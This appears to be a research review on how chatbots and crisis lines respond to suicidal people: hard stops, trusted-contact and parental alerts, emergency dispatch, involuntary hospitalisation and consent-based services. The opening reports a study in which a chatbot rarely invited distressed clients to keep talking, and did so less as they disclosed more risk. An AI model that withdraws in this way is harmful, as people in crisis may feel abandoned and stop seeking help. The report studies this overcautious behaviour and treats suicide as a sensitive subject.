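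The model almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, but it invited them to keep talking in only 14% of its 829 replies. The invitations also became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% if they did so in the first message and 0.8% if they did so in the seventh. Judd and colleagues warn that people may experience this as abandonment and stop looking for help.

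The researchers attribute the model's withdrawal to the mounting signs of risk. But the clients disclosed one new risk factor in every message, so the number of risk factors always rose with the length of the conversation, and the model might have issued fewer invitations in any long conversation. To tell the difference, the researchers would have needed equally long conversations in which the risk stayed the same. The model was roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini, so today's leading chatbots may behave quite differently. And since no real users took part, the study can't show how anyone in crisis would react.

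Both sides are guessing about what people do after a hard stop, when the chatbot gives a helpline number and ends the conversation. Defenders would have a strong case if most people contacted the helpline, as would critics if most stayed alone or opened another chatbot with fewer safeguards. A company could find out by randomly giving some users a hard stop and others the same number with an offer to keep talking, then asking both groups the next day what they did. No such trial appears to exist.

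The strongest argument for a hard stop is that conversation with a chatbot is unproven, but giving users a number with no conversation is also unproven, so the argument does not yet justify a hard stop. The studies that favour helplines followed people who had got through to one, whereas a hard stop leaves users to do that alone. The Koko trial did not test a hard stop either, because everyone could go on using the app after seeing the list of services.

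A hard stop is easier to defend for a product that can't hold a safe conversation about suicide, such as a homework helper whose developer has added no safeguards. A kind sentence and a helpline number may well be the least bad response it can give. A more capable chatbot can refuse to give dangerous information and still talk with the person about why they wanted it.

Ajmani and colleagues propose that chatbots act as a "bridge" to other people, helping users prepare to contact someone instead of repeating a helpline number. A chatbot might ask whom the user could see tomorrow, or help them practise the first sentence of a difficult conversation. This approach takes users' reluctance seriously without treating it as final, and it suits people whose crisis has built up over weeks. It offers much less to someone who intends to act within the hour and refuses to contact anyone.

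## Alerting others and emergency intervention

When someone in danger refuses to contact anyone, a helper can still do it for them. The person's consent to this varies. The most consensual option is to alert someone the person chose in advance. Someone in crisis may also agree to an ambulance during the conversation, and a parent may be alerted even if the teenager would prefer otherwise. The least consensual option is active rescue against the person's will, which can lead to involuntary hospital treatment. OpenAI has built alerts to chosen contacts and to parents, but most of the evidence concerns emergency services and hospitals.

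### A contact chosen in advance

In May 2026 OpenAI began to let adult ChatGPT users agree to an alert before they need one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps. For Daniel, the fictional chef with the safety plan, they would go like this:

1. Daniel opens his settings and nominates one adult, his brother Tom.
2. Tom gets an invitation that explains the role. The feature starts only if he accepts within a week. If he declines, Daniel can ask someone else.
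3. Months later, OpenAI's automated monitoring flags a conversation in which Daniel seems to be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT tells Daniel that OpenAI may notify Tom. It encourages him to contact Tom himself and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, Tom gets a short message by email, text or app. It tells him that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks him to check in and links to advice on how to talk about it. It leaves out what Daniel wrote.

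The notice in step 4 gives Daniel a chance to tell Tom first, in his own words, which his safety plan was meant to help him do. It also keeps OpenAI from acting without his knowledge. But it lets someone who doesn't want anyone to intervene know to stop typing. Daniel can also remove Tom as his contact at any time, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether that cancels an alert already under review.

Mental health care has a similar tool, the psychiatric advance directive, in which a person with a mental illness records how they want to be treated in a future crisis. It rests on the view that a decision made while calm should still count during the crisis. If Daniel can undo his choice mid-crisis, an alert will only go out with his current consent, but it will be least reliable when he most needs it.

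An hour is quick for a human review, but it is slow for some crises. By the shorter of Coppersmith's estimates, a period of severe suicidal desire lasts 1.4 hours, so Tom might not get the alert until most of it had passed. The alert could still help someone who has been struggling all evening or who will feel the same way tomorrow, but it can do little for someone who has already begun to act.

Tom also learns very little from the message. He can't tell whether Daniel was talking about tonight, so he may wait until morning, or call the police at once without Daniel's agreement. A crisis counsellor talking to a worried relative can do more to prevent both mistakes. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), a supplementary guide for the US crisis line's centres, suggests a three-way call with the person at risk. It also tells counsellors to find out whether the relative could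 put dangerous items out of reach, keep watch until an appointment or go with the person to hospital. Daniel's safety plan had Aunt Ruth as a second choice, but OpenAI allows only one contact, so nobody gets the message if Tom is at work.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how many people have signed up, how many alerts have gone out or what happened afterwards. The feature can't help people who have nobody to nominate. It may also miss many of those in the worst state, since participants in Varadarajan's survey with more severe conditions wanted escalation less.

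### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of an earlier feature for teenagers. Parents or guardians who have linked their account to a teenager's can get an alert when the teenager's ChatGPT conversations show signs of acute distress. Unlike Daniel, the teenager doesn't choose which adult is alerted.

There are good reasons to treat teenagers differently. Parents are responsible for their children and usually live with them, so they can stay close and make the home safer that same evening. Most of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it, so an alert may be the first sign any adult sees.

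But conflict with other people often triggers a teenager's suicide attempt, as Albaum and colleagues noted, and the conflict may be with the parent who gets the alert. An anxious or angry parent may demand to see the conversation, which could reveal a relationship or a sexual orientation that the teenager kept private for good reason. A teenager who expects this can open an account that isn't linked to a parent's, or use a different chatbot. A school counsellor could ask what would happen at home if the parents knew, and might bring in an aunt or a teacher instead. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) mentions a similar idea, letting teenagers name a trusted emergency contact with their parents' oversight.

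### Emergency services, with and without consent

The 988 Lifeline has written rules for when talking is no longer enough. Under its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors ask everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The supplementary guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation. If the person has had such thoughts, the counsellor then assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability to act on it and what is holding them back.

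Once a counsellor judges someone to be at imminent risk, the policy requires the least invasive step that would keep the person safe. Daniel might agree to have Tom come over, or to see a mobile crisis team (mental health workers who travel to people in crisis). If nothing milder would be enough, the counsellor tries to get him to agree to an ambulance.

Sending emergency services without consent is the last resort. But if someone at imminent risk can't or won't do anything to stay safe, or if an attempt is already in progress, the counsellor must request help "with or without" the person's consent. Counsellors can consult a supervisor at any hour. A supervisor reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, and the centre must check that responders reached the person.

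The line adopted rules of this kind because counsellors had been doing too little. In a 2007 study by Brian Mishara and colleagues, observers listened to 33 calls in which a suicide attempt was under way. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services in six calls, and in eight the callers changed their minds. In the other 19, the observers heard nothing that reduced the danger. The network finished introducing its first national policy on imminent risk in 2012, according to *Helping callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Draper, Murphy and colleagues, 2015). A revision in December 2022 dropped the term "active rescue", but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that little had changed in practice.

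Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, studied how counsellors at eight centres handled 491 calls from people they considered to be at imminent risk. The counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement on 24.6% of the calls and with it on 19.1%. On 39.1%, they judged that the danger had eased enough during the call to make a rescue unnecessary. The researchers did not follow up with callers to check whether the counsellors were right.

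*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) gives newer and much larger figures. Christopher Drapeau worked for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs 988, and collected reports from local centres for the four years to September 2023.

| | Calls | Share of all calls | Share of imminent-risk calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls answered | 1,968,317 | 100% | |
| Caller at imminent risk | 66,209 | 3.4% | 100% |
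| Emergency services sent with consent | 16,779 | 0.9% | 25.3% |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 16,402 | 0.8% | 24.8% |
| Emergency services sent, but person not found | 5,578 | 0.3% | 8.4% |

The last column is approximate, because centres count dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately and don't all define them the same way. Reporting was also voluntary. Still, the share without consent is almost the same as in Gould's study a decade earlier.

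988 Lifeline says on its website that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, and that over half of those dispatches have the caller's consent. In Drapeau's table, 43% of dispatches had recorded consent. Excluding people whom responders couldn't find raises that figure to just over half.

Koko's app told users who feared the police that helplines send emergency services without consent in less than 1% of cases. That is accurate as an average over all calls, most of which come from people in no immediate danger. For callers whom a counsellor considers to be at imminent risk, the figure is about one in four. A chatbot that gives only the first figure will mislead someone who wants to know what will happen if they tell a counsellor that they mean to die tonight. The likelihood may also depend on which centre answers the call. In a 2007 sample of four centres that Drapeau cites, the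 share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

### What follows involuntary hospital care

An active rescue often ends in an emergency department, where a doctor decides whether to keep the person in hospital. Suicide rates are extremely high among people who have recently left psychiatric hospitals. *Association of Timely Outpatient Mental Health Services for Youths After Psychiatric Hospitalization* gives a rate about 100 times the general population's in the first three months after discharge, and still more than 30 times as high years later. These figures appear to come from a 2017 pooled analysis by Daniel Chung and colleagues. For the first week, *Follow-Up Timing After Discharge and Suicide Risk* cites a pooled rate of 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year), or roughly one death that week for every 1,800 patients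 discharged.

These figures don't show that hospitals cause suicides. People enter psychiatric hospitals because they are very ill, often because they are suicidal, so their suicide rate would be high whatever the hospital did. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a review, makes the same point. The figures also include people who went to hospital willingly. But they do show that admission doesn't guarantee a person's safety, because many patients are still in danger when they leave.

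To measure the effect of a hospital stay, researchers need to compare similar patients, some of whom are hospitalised and some of whom go home. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, found something close to this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When police bring someone in for an involuntary evaluation there, the next available emergency doctor usually takes the case, so chance largely determines whether the patient sees a strict or a lenient doctor. Doctors near the lenient end hospitalised 64% of the people they evaluated, while those near the strict end hospitalised 93%. The study covered 16,630 people aged 18 to 64, all on their first evaluation.

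As a simplified example, suppose strict doctors hospitalise 90 of every 100 patients and lenient doctors hospitalise 65. Patients are assigned to doctors at random, so the two groups should be about equally ill, and 25 in every 100 are borderline cases, hospitalised only if they see a strict doctor. Now suppose the strict doctors' patients have one extra death for every 400 people. The method attributes that death to the 100 borderline cases among them, so hospital care has raised the risk of death in borderline cases by one percentage point.

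The researchers estimate that 1.1% of borderline patients would have died by suicide or drug overdose within three months if released, and that hospitalisation raised this by 1.0 percentage point, nearly doubling it. They estimate that it also raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%. Marginal Revolution's *Is involuntary hospitalization working?* (2025) reprints a later summary of the study, which reports that deaths more than doubled.

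The researchers suspect that hospitalisation disrupts people's lives. In borderline cases, patients who were hospitalised earned about $1,100 (19%) less in the following quarter, and more of them used a homeless shelter for the first time in at least a year. They were no more likely to receive outpatient treatment afterwards.

This is the best evidence available on involuntary hospitalisation, and it is worrying, but it applies only to borderline cases, about 43% of the people evaluated. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"* states that it would be wrong to conclude that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good. Allegheny County also hospitalises 78% of the people it evaluates, so a borderline patient there may be less ill than one in a county that hospitalises a smaller share. Nearly half the patients had been reported as a danger to others,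 and the death figures combine suicides with accidental overdoses. The researchers also have to assume that the first doctor affects what happens later only by deciding who stays in hospital. That is plausible, because other doctors provide the treatment on the ward, but nobody can prove it.

For a chatbot company, the study's most important limitation is that everyone in it had already been taken to an emergency department. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the harm or benefit of being picked up, which is the step a company would trigger. Emanuel and colleagues also tried to measure that effect, by comparing county officials whose approval rates for evaluation requests ranged from 73% to 95%. They found no significant effect on deaths or violent crime, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

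They also cite a California study of people who came to emergency departments after harming themselves, which found no clear evidence that hospitalisation reduced their suicide risk. In another study, patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later, though people in a worse state may also be more likely to feel coerced.

### The case for force

988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that involuntary hospitalisation has drawbacks and that police responses may not work well, but it still defends acting without consent. Its main reason is that most suicidal people remain ambivalent about dying until the end. A person who contacts a suicide prevention line presumably does so because part of them wants to live, and a counsellor who sends help is siding with that part. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because someone who opens ChatGPT for help with a letter hasn't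 chosen a suicide prevention service. Still, telling anyone about a plan to die may be a sign of the same ambivalence.

The brevity of crises is another reason to intervene. If the most severe state often passes within hours, someone kept alive through it may be glad the next day that they survived, and a person who has died can't reconsider. Losing a night's freedom is a serious harm, but most people recover from it.

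The best-known evidence comes from a 1978 study by Richard Seiden, who traced 515 people whom others had physically stopped from attempting suicide, in some cases decades earlier. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, which is strong evidence against the belief that people who are stopped will find another way. Seiden also followed 184 people treated in an emergency room after other suicide attempts, but he had no comparison group of similar people whom nobody had stopped, so the study can't show how many would have survived without intervention. The 515 people were also stopped by someone who was there in person, whereas police sent to an address because of a typed message may arrive too late or find someone who was never going to act.

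The case for emergency intervention is clearest when an attempt is already in progress, because the person may need urgent medical treatment and may soon be unable to ask for it. Gould's study included 99 such calls, and emergency services were sent in response to about three-quarters of them. For ethical reasons, no trial has measured how many lives this saves.

Emanuel's results don't contradict any of this. The study couldn't measure the effect of hospitalisation on people whom every doctor would hospitalise, and they are the ones most likely to benefit. A simple comparison of everyone who was hospitalised with everyone who went home showed no significant difference in deaths. The researchers point out that this could mean hospitalisation harms borderline patients and protects others. Overall, the evidence supports using force when someone has begun an attempt or is clearly about to, but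 gives much less support for using it on people who merely seem to be at high risk.

### The duty to protect and reports to the police

Clinicians deciding whether to break a patient's confidence can turn to the law and their professional rules. In *Tarasoff*, the best-known American case, California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. Two years later, a California appeal court declined to extend this into a duty to warn the parents of a suicidal patient. The details vary by state and country, but clinicians can still be liable for failing to take proper care of a patient they know to be suicidal, and in many places they may break confidentiality to prevent a death.

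These duties don't pass automatically to a software company, because they depend on a relationship that a chatbot's users don't have with its developer. A clinician has agreed to treat the patient, has usually met them and knows their name, and can lose a licence for a serious mistake. Clinicians must also keep most of what they hear confidential, while Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots lack protections equivalent to US health privacy law. A company may have only an email address and a conversation that might be fiction. Courts or legislators could still give companies a duty to protect, but they would have to decide what it requires of an organisation that can't examine anyone.

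A company could also voluntarily take on a duty to send help, as 988 has in effect done. Only 15% of the counsellors in Gould's study were licensed clinicians, and 43% were volunteers. Their obligation to send help comes from the line's own policy. That policy also provides a supervisor to consult, working agreements with local emergency services and a review after every dispatch. A company that dispatched help without these safeguards would be adopting only the most dangerous part of the policy.

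In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might report users to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. The California courts drew a similar distinction. But in September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz still knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of Trusted Contact doesn't mention police reports either, only that ChatGPT encourages users to contact emergency services themselves when appropriate.

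Reporting users to the police would lead to a very large number of visits, many of them to people who would never have attempted suicide. In Drapeau's table, the rate of emergency dispatches without consent is 0.8%. If OpenAI applied that rate to the 1.2 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, it would make about 10,000 dispatches a week. The centres in the table made 16,402 dispatches in four years. The 0.8% rate is probably too low for a group selected for signs of planning or intent, because most 988 callers are not at imminent risk.

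Responders would also have to find the person. According to CBS News, 988 counsellors can't see exactly where a caller is, though in rare situations they can ask an emergency dispatcher to try to locate the call. Even so, responders failed to find the person in 14% of the dispatches Drapeau studied. A chatbot company might have a billing address or a rough location from the user's internet connection, but police relying on either could go to the wrong home. The company would also need arrangements with emergency services in every country where it has users.

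A company could instead pass urgent cases to a crisis line, whose counsellors have more practice at making this decision. But when the person in danger isn't on the call, counsellors have less information and fewer options, and they tend to be more cautious. Gould's team later studied calls from people worried about someone else at imminent risk, and emergency services were contacted in 58.1% of them. A company that handed over a user's details to avoid involving the police could easily involve them anyway. If the user agrees to join the conversation, the counsellor has a chance to make a rescue unnecessary, as Gould's counsellors believed they had done in about four calls out of ten.

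## Approaches built on autonomy and non-coercion

Some crisis services promise not to send anyone to a person in crisis without that person's consent. Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers have listened to people in despair since 1953, makes this promise to most adults in Britain and Ireland. Trans Lifeline, a North American helpline staffed by transgender people, and Alternatives to Suicide, a network of support groups, make fewer exceptions. All three hope the people they support will live, and none helps anyone to die.

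### Three services and their exceptions

Samaritans volunteers don't give advice. According to *Contact a Samaritan*, they treat callers as the experts on their own lives and support their decisions. Samaritans' *Our mission vision and values* explains that telling people what to do "takes responsibility away from them".

Samaritans volunteers can't see a caller's number, and callers don't have to give a name. The charity lists eight exceptions to confidentiality, most of which concern danger to other people, legal orders or abuse of the service. Under another, volunteers will call an ambulance for a caller who seems unable to make rational decisions. The charity's examples are an adult who doesn't understand the risks, can't remember the situation they are in, or loses consciousness during the call. The same exception covers anyone under 18.

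Samaritans' *Our principles* reports that in one year volunteers raised 3,790 safeguarding concerns and the charity made 1,198 referrals to outside services such as the ambulance service or police. Samaritans answers a call for help every ten seconds, about 3.2 million a year, so roughly one contact in 2,600 led to a referral. The 988 centres that Drapeau studied sent emergency services on about one call in 60. The comparison is rough, because the Samaritans figure may leave out ambulances that callers asked for, and volunteers often have no address to send anyone to.

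Trans Lifeline's callers often ask, "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?" The organization's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* says the answer is "generally" no. Operators contact the authorities only if the caller asks them to, there is a credible threat to someone else, or child abuse laws require it.

Alternatives to Suicide began in western Massachusetts in 2008. *The "Alternatives to Suicide" Approach to Crisis* (Wildflower Alliance, 2022) describes 90-minute groups that meet outside clinical settings, with two facilitators who talk openly about their own experience of suicidal thoughts. People can attend without a referral and may sit in silence. Under the *Alternatives to Suicide Groups Charter* (Western Mass RLC, 2020), members are responsible to one another, but not "for or over" one another. Facilitators and members all agree not to call the police,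 crisis services or relatives about something that happens in the group, unless someone there faces violence.

Facilitators in the groups use validation (treating a person's pain as real), curiosity (asking what it means to them), vulnerability (sharing some of their own pain) and community (offering a group to come back to). In *My reflections on working with suicidal patients*, Schonberg, who has been a psychiatric patient and now works on a US community mental health team, considers vulnerability the hardest of these for professionals, whose training teaches them to keep their distance. Schonberg calls the last element "connection".

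| When the service may involve outsiders | Samaritans | Trans Lifeline | Alternatives to Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person asks for it | Yes | Yes | Yes; the charter rules out only involuntary help |
| An adult seems unable to decide | Yes | Not among its exceptions | Not among its exceptions |
| The person is under 18 | Yes, if seriously worried | Only where child abuse laws apply | Not among its exceptions |
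| Someone else is in danger | Yes | Yes, if the threat is credible | If the threat is to someone in the group |

### What the helper does differently

Suppose Daniel phones a helpline at one in the morning and says he wants to die, but he hasn't begun an attempt. The table compares a counsellor who follows a risk protocol like 988's with a helper who won't act without his consent. The times are illustrative.

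| | Counsellor with a risk protocol | Helper who needs consent |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | Asks what has happened tonight | Asks the same, and tells him that nobody will come unless he wants them to |
| Minute 5 | Asks about recent suicidal thoughts and whether he has harmed himself today | May ask about suicide too, but not to decide whether to send someone |
| Minute 10 | Asks about his intent, his ability to act on it and what is holding him back | Asks when he began to think his family would manage without him |
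| Minute 20 | Works towards steps that would keep him safe tonight | Stays with the subject, lets him go quiet, and asks if there is anyone they could contact together |
| Minute 40, if he has refused everything | Requests emergency services if the risk seems imminent | Keeps talking, and may offer help again |

Both helpers may be equally kind, but Daniel can speak more freely to the second because nothing he says will lead to a response he hasn't agreed to. The first is more likely to find out if he is about to attempt suicide.

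The services disagree about how directly to ask about suicide. Samaritans asks about it in every call, according to Nightline Association's *Suicide calls*. Wildflower Alliance wants helpers to replace questions such as "Do you have a plan?" with ones such as "Did something painful happen recently?" Caroline Mazel-Carlton, the groups' director of training, explains in Cutler and Mazel-Carlton's *Introducing Alternatives to Suicide* that risk questions turn the conversation towards who will act and how, and away from why.

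That is a fair criticism of a counsellor who asks nothing else. But asking about suicide doesn't appear to make people more suicidal, and a helper who never asks about a plan can't help put anything dangerous out of reach. Samaritans shows that a service can promise not to use force and still ask about suicide.

### The argument for consent

The case for these rules goes roughly as follows.

1. People often hide suicidal thoughts when telling someone could lead to force.
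2. Force seriously harms some suicidal people.
3. Adults who are able to make their own decisions have a right to refuse help.
4. Outside help should therefore depend on the person's consent.

The arguments that forced intervention harms people and discourages them from speaking openly don't establish that services should reject it, because force also keeps some people alive, and nobody knows whether it prevents more deaths than it causes. The argument that people have a right to refuse help doesn't depend on that comparison, but it covers only adults who are able to decide. A service that relies on this right can make exceptions for children and for people who are badly confused, as Samaritans does. A service mainly concerned that callers will stay silent has reason to make as few exceptions as possible, since each one gives callers something to fear. This may be why Trans Lifeline's rules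 against intervening without consent are stricter.

### Fear of force as a reason for silence

The most direct evidence is Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber's 2020 study of 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% said they had feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all a forced hospital stay, which some expected even for mild suicidal thoughts. Shame was a less common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

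A clinician in the referral school could accept all of this and still think therapists should keep the power to hospitalise clients. Therapists rarely hospitalise anyone for mild suicidal thoughts, so some of these clients feared something unlikely to happen. Blanchard and Farber recommended that therapists explain clearly what does and doesn't lead to hospital, which they can do without giving up that power.

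Trans Lifeline surveyed about 800 trans people in the United States in October 2015. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. About a quarter of respondents reported contact with police or emergency workers because of a crisis call. If the 70% and the quarter both refer to the whole sample, only about 240 people had ever called a hotline, yet about 200 had such contact. Such a high rate is hard to reconcile with Drapeau's figures, unless many of the calls came from relatives or bystanders. The survey is better evidence that trans people fear calling hotlines than of how often hotlines send the police.

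In a 2018 survey by Wildflower Alliance, 90% of respondents said the most important thing about the groups was being able to talk about anything without consequences such as forced hospitalisation. They had chosen groups that promise this, so other suicidal people may care less about it. Some chatbot users value the same freedom. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) quotes a woman, bereaved by her partner's suicide, who credits ChatGPT with saving her life. She could tell it she was suicidal without anyone calling the police.

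Fear of force clearly keeps some people quiet, but there are other reasons. Hesitant visitors to the Dutch helpline most often thought their problems weren't serious enough, and a promise about the police would not help them. No study appears to have shown that people tell more to a service that makes the promise than to a similar one that doesn't, or that telling more prevents deaths. A helpline could start by randomly showing website visitors either its usual page or one that explains exactly when it sends help, and counting how many in each group make contact.

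### Harm from force

Trans people have particular reasons to fear an unwanted rescue. Trans Lifeline's *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists ambulance and hospital bills, police violence, placement on a ward for the wrong gender and loss of access to transition-related care. Emergency workers may also reveal to a young caller's parents that their child is trans, and the caller could lose their home as a result.

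The list doesn't establish how often these things happen after a helpline sends someone, and Trans Lifeline overstates some of its claims. Trans Lifeline calls unwanted rescue "a very common occurrence" on US hotlines, but Drapeau's figures support that only for callers at imminent risk, if at all. The fact sheet also cites a 2021 study by Nev Jones and colleagues as evidence that trans young people disclose less after forced hospitalisation, but the study was about young people in general. Jones's team interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27, some of whom kept seeing a clinician while hiding suicidal thoughts. Mazel-Carlton's claim that acute hospitalisation "only increases suicide rates" is also too strong, because the best evidence of harm applies only to borderline cases.

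People can also be coerced into formally accepting help. Voluntary patients can feel coerced too, as the title of the review *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation* suggests. If a counsellor tells Daniel that an ambulance will come whether or not he agrees, the centre may record his "all right, then" as consent. Some of the dispatches that Drapeau's centres recorded as consensual may have happened this way. Patients in the review wanted less coercive alternatives, such as teams that treat people at home. Even the US crisis line's *Suicide Safety Policy* (988 Lifeline, 2023) requires centres to collect information on local alternatives to emergency services.

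### Whether a person in crisis can decide

Adults can generally refuse medical treatment, even if it would save their lives, as long as they have capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision when it arises. The law in England and Wales presumes that adults have capacity. A person lacks it if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a decision. An unwise choice doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity. Mental health law makes an exception to the right to refuse treatment by letting doctors detain and treat some people who have capacity. Supporters of the autonomy school see this as unequal treatment of people with mental illness.

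When a suicidal person's capacity to decide is in doubt, the difficulty is often in weighing information. Someone with the tunnel vision described by patients in O'Connor's review may know exactly what death means and still be unable to give any weight to having felt differently a few days earlier. Samaritans' examples of incapacity don't cover this situation, though the charity doesn't present them as a complete list.

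Peter Lepping and colleagues pooled studies of decision-making capacity in 2015. On average, 45% of patients in psychiatric settings lacked it, compared with 34% in ordinary medical settings. People with a mental illness may therefore still have capacity, but a service that always assumes it will often be wrong about the most unwell people. A phone volunteer can't examine a caller to assess capacity, and a chatbot has even less information.

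Opponents of the consent rule also point out that suicidal crises are often brief and ambivalent. Seiden's study suggests that most people who are stopped don't go on to die by suicide, and later studies of people treated in hospital after harming themselves had similar results. Robert Carroll and colleagues pooled these later studies in 2014 and estimated that 1.6% of patients died by suicide within a year and 3.9% within five years. These rates are far higher than the general population's, but they mean that about 96 in 100 patients had not died by suicide five years later. Many of the patients had never intended to die, so the figures are less informative about people who had.

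On this view, stopping Daniel tonight protects the choice he would make tomorrow. Even John Stuart Mill, who opposed almost all interference with people for their own good, thought it right to hold back someone about to walk into a danger they didn't know about. Some later philosophers would allow stopping someone briefly to find out whether they have thought through a dangerous choice.

Defenders of consent reply that if a crisis may pass in an hour or two, the helper should keep talking for that long. They add that a later change of mind doesn't prove the person was incapable of deciding, since people regret many decisions that were theirs to make. They also argue that a police visit followed by days on a locked ward is much more than a short delay.

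These replies are persuasive while the person is still talking and hasn't acted, but much weaker once an attempt has begun. Mishara and Weisstub's *Resolving Ethical Dilemmas in Suicide Prevention* contrasts Samaritans, which respects a caller's right to decide to die by suicide, with US helplines, which must intervene during an attempt even against the caller's will. If a caller who seems to have capacity refuses an ambulance, a Samaritans volunteer may have to wait until the caller becomes confused or loses consciousness before sending one. By then treatment may come too late, and the volunteer may not know where the caller is. Most people who survive an attempt don't go on to die by suicide, so waiting is a very serious risk to take to respect a decision made during an acute crisis.

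The case for intervention is stronger with children, because adults have a duty to protect them and children's judgement is still developing. In England, a child under 16 who understands a treatment well enough can consent to it, but a court can override anyone under 18 who refuses life-saving treatment. Trans Lifeline has no general exception for minors because, for some of its young callers, the family is part of the danger. That is a good argument against automatically telling parents, but a weaker one against telling any adult, since a service can go to social workers instead, as Samaritans sometimes does. Even then, some teenagers will say less if they know about the exception.

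### Moderate and radical versions

The moderate autonomy position restricts only what a helper may do. A helper can believe that suicide is nearly always a terrible mistake, say so, and still refuse to send the police to a competent adult. Samaritans' *Assisted Dying Policy Brief* states that the charity wants fewer people to die by suicide. The charity takes no side on assisted dying, partly because someone in distress might avoid a helpline that had taken one.

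The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz went much further in *Fatal Freedom* (1999), regarding suicide as a basic right and forced prevention as an abuse of state power. He also opposed physician-assisted suicide because it would give doctors control over a choice he thought belonged to the individual.

In *Undoing Suicidism* (2023), the scholar Alexandre Baril argues that society oppresses suicidal people by silencing them and treating their wishes as symptoms. Unlike Szasz, Baril wants society to support suicidal people whether they choose to live or die, including through access to assisted suicide. Baril also expects that some people would choose to live if they could talk without fear, which overlaps with the moderate argument about silence. But offering help to die could lead to deaths that would not otherwise have happened, including among people whose crisis would have passed. None of the three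 services offers such help.

The philosopher David Velleman rejects even the right that Szasz defends. In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, he denies that people are entitled to end their lives solely because of the benefits they would gain or the harms they would avoid. One reason is that other people, such as the person's children, have a stake in that life. His main point is that a person's interests matter only because the person does, so it makes little sense to sacrifice the person for the sake of those interests. This is an objection to Szasz and Baril, but not to the moderate position, which doesn't claim that anyone has a right to die. Even if Daniel would be wrong to end his life, it doesn't follow that a helpline should send police to his flat.

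The World Health Organization and the UN human rights office also oppose coercion. Their October 2023 guidance, *Mental health, human rights and legislation*, urges governments to end forced hospitalisation and treatment and to base mental health care on free and informed consent. It is stricter than Samaritans' rules in that it rejects using capacity tests to take decisions away from people. Under the guidance, others should instead help the person decide or, if that is impossible, follow the best available interpretation of what the person would want.

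The guidance isn't binding, and most countries still allow involuntary treatment. Many psychiatrists object that it gives too little protection to severely ill people, such as those who refuse help because of a delusion. Interpreting what the person would want may permit a rescue in some of these cases, but it brings back much of the judgement that a capacity test requires. The guidance calls on countries to stop treating suicide attempts as crimes, partly so that people feel able to ask for help, but it doesn't endorse a right to suicide.

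### Evidence from peer groups and peer-run houses

Very little research tests whether a promise of non-coercion saves lives. *Lived experience peer support programs for suicide prevention*, a 2020 review, found only an internal feedback survey for Alternatives to Suicide. Wildflower Alliance cites a 2019 Australian evaluation in which participants seemed better able to notice suicidal thoughts without being overwhelmed by them. Neither the survey nor the evaluation can show whether the groups prevent attempts.

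There is more evidence on peer support in general, but it is not much stronger. *Peer-Led Models Focussed on Emotional Distress and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reviews 59 papers, 37 of them about suicide. Most of the adequately described programmes were popular and reported better mood, coping or social connection. But about a third of the papers did not properly describe what the peers did beyond running the programme. In one reviewed study, peers in an emergency department helped patients write more complete safety plans than other staff did, so peer support and safety planning can work together.

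The largest recent trial of peer support found no clear benefit. Pfeiffer, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Peer Support Intervention for Suicide Prevention Among High-Risk Adults in Michigan*, recruited 455 psychiatric inpatients with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. All received usual care and follow-up contact from the researchers, and half also received three months of support from a trained peer who had been suicidal. Among those the researchers could follow, 14.9% of the peer group and 17.2% of the comparison group attempted suicide within six months. Two people died by suicide, both in the peer group, but each had met their peer only once.

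Pfeiffer and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.09. This interval looks far too narrow for a trial in which only 52 people are known to have made an attempt. If it were correct, it would nearly rule out any important effect. A simple calculation from the raw numbers gives an odds ratio of 0.84, with an interval from about 0.47 to 1.53, so peer support could have roughly halved the odds of an attempt or raised them by about half.

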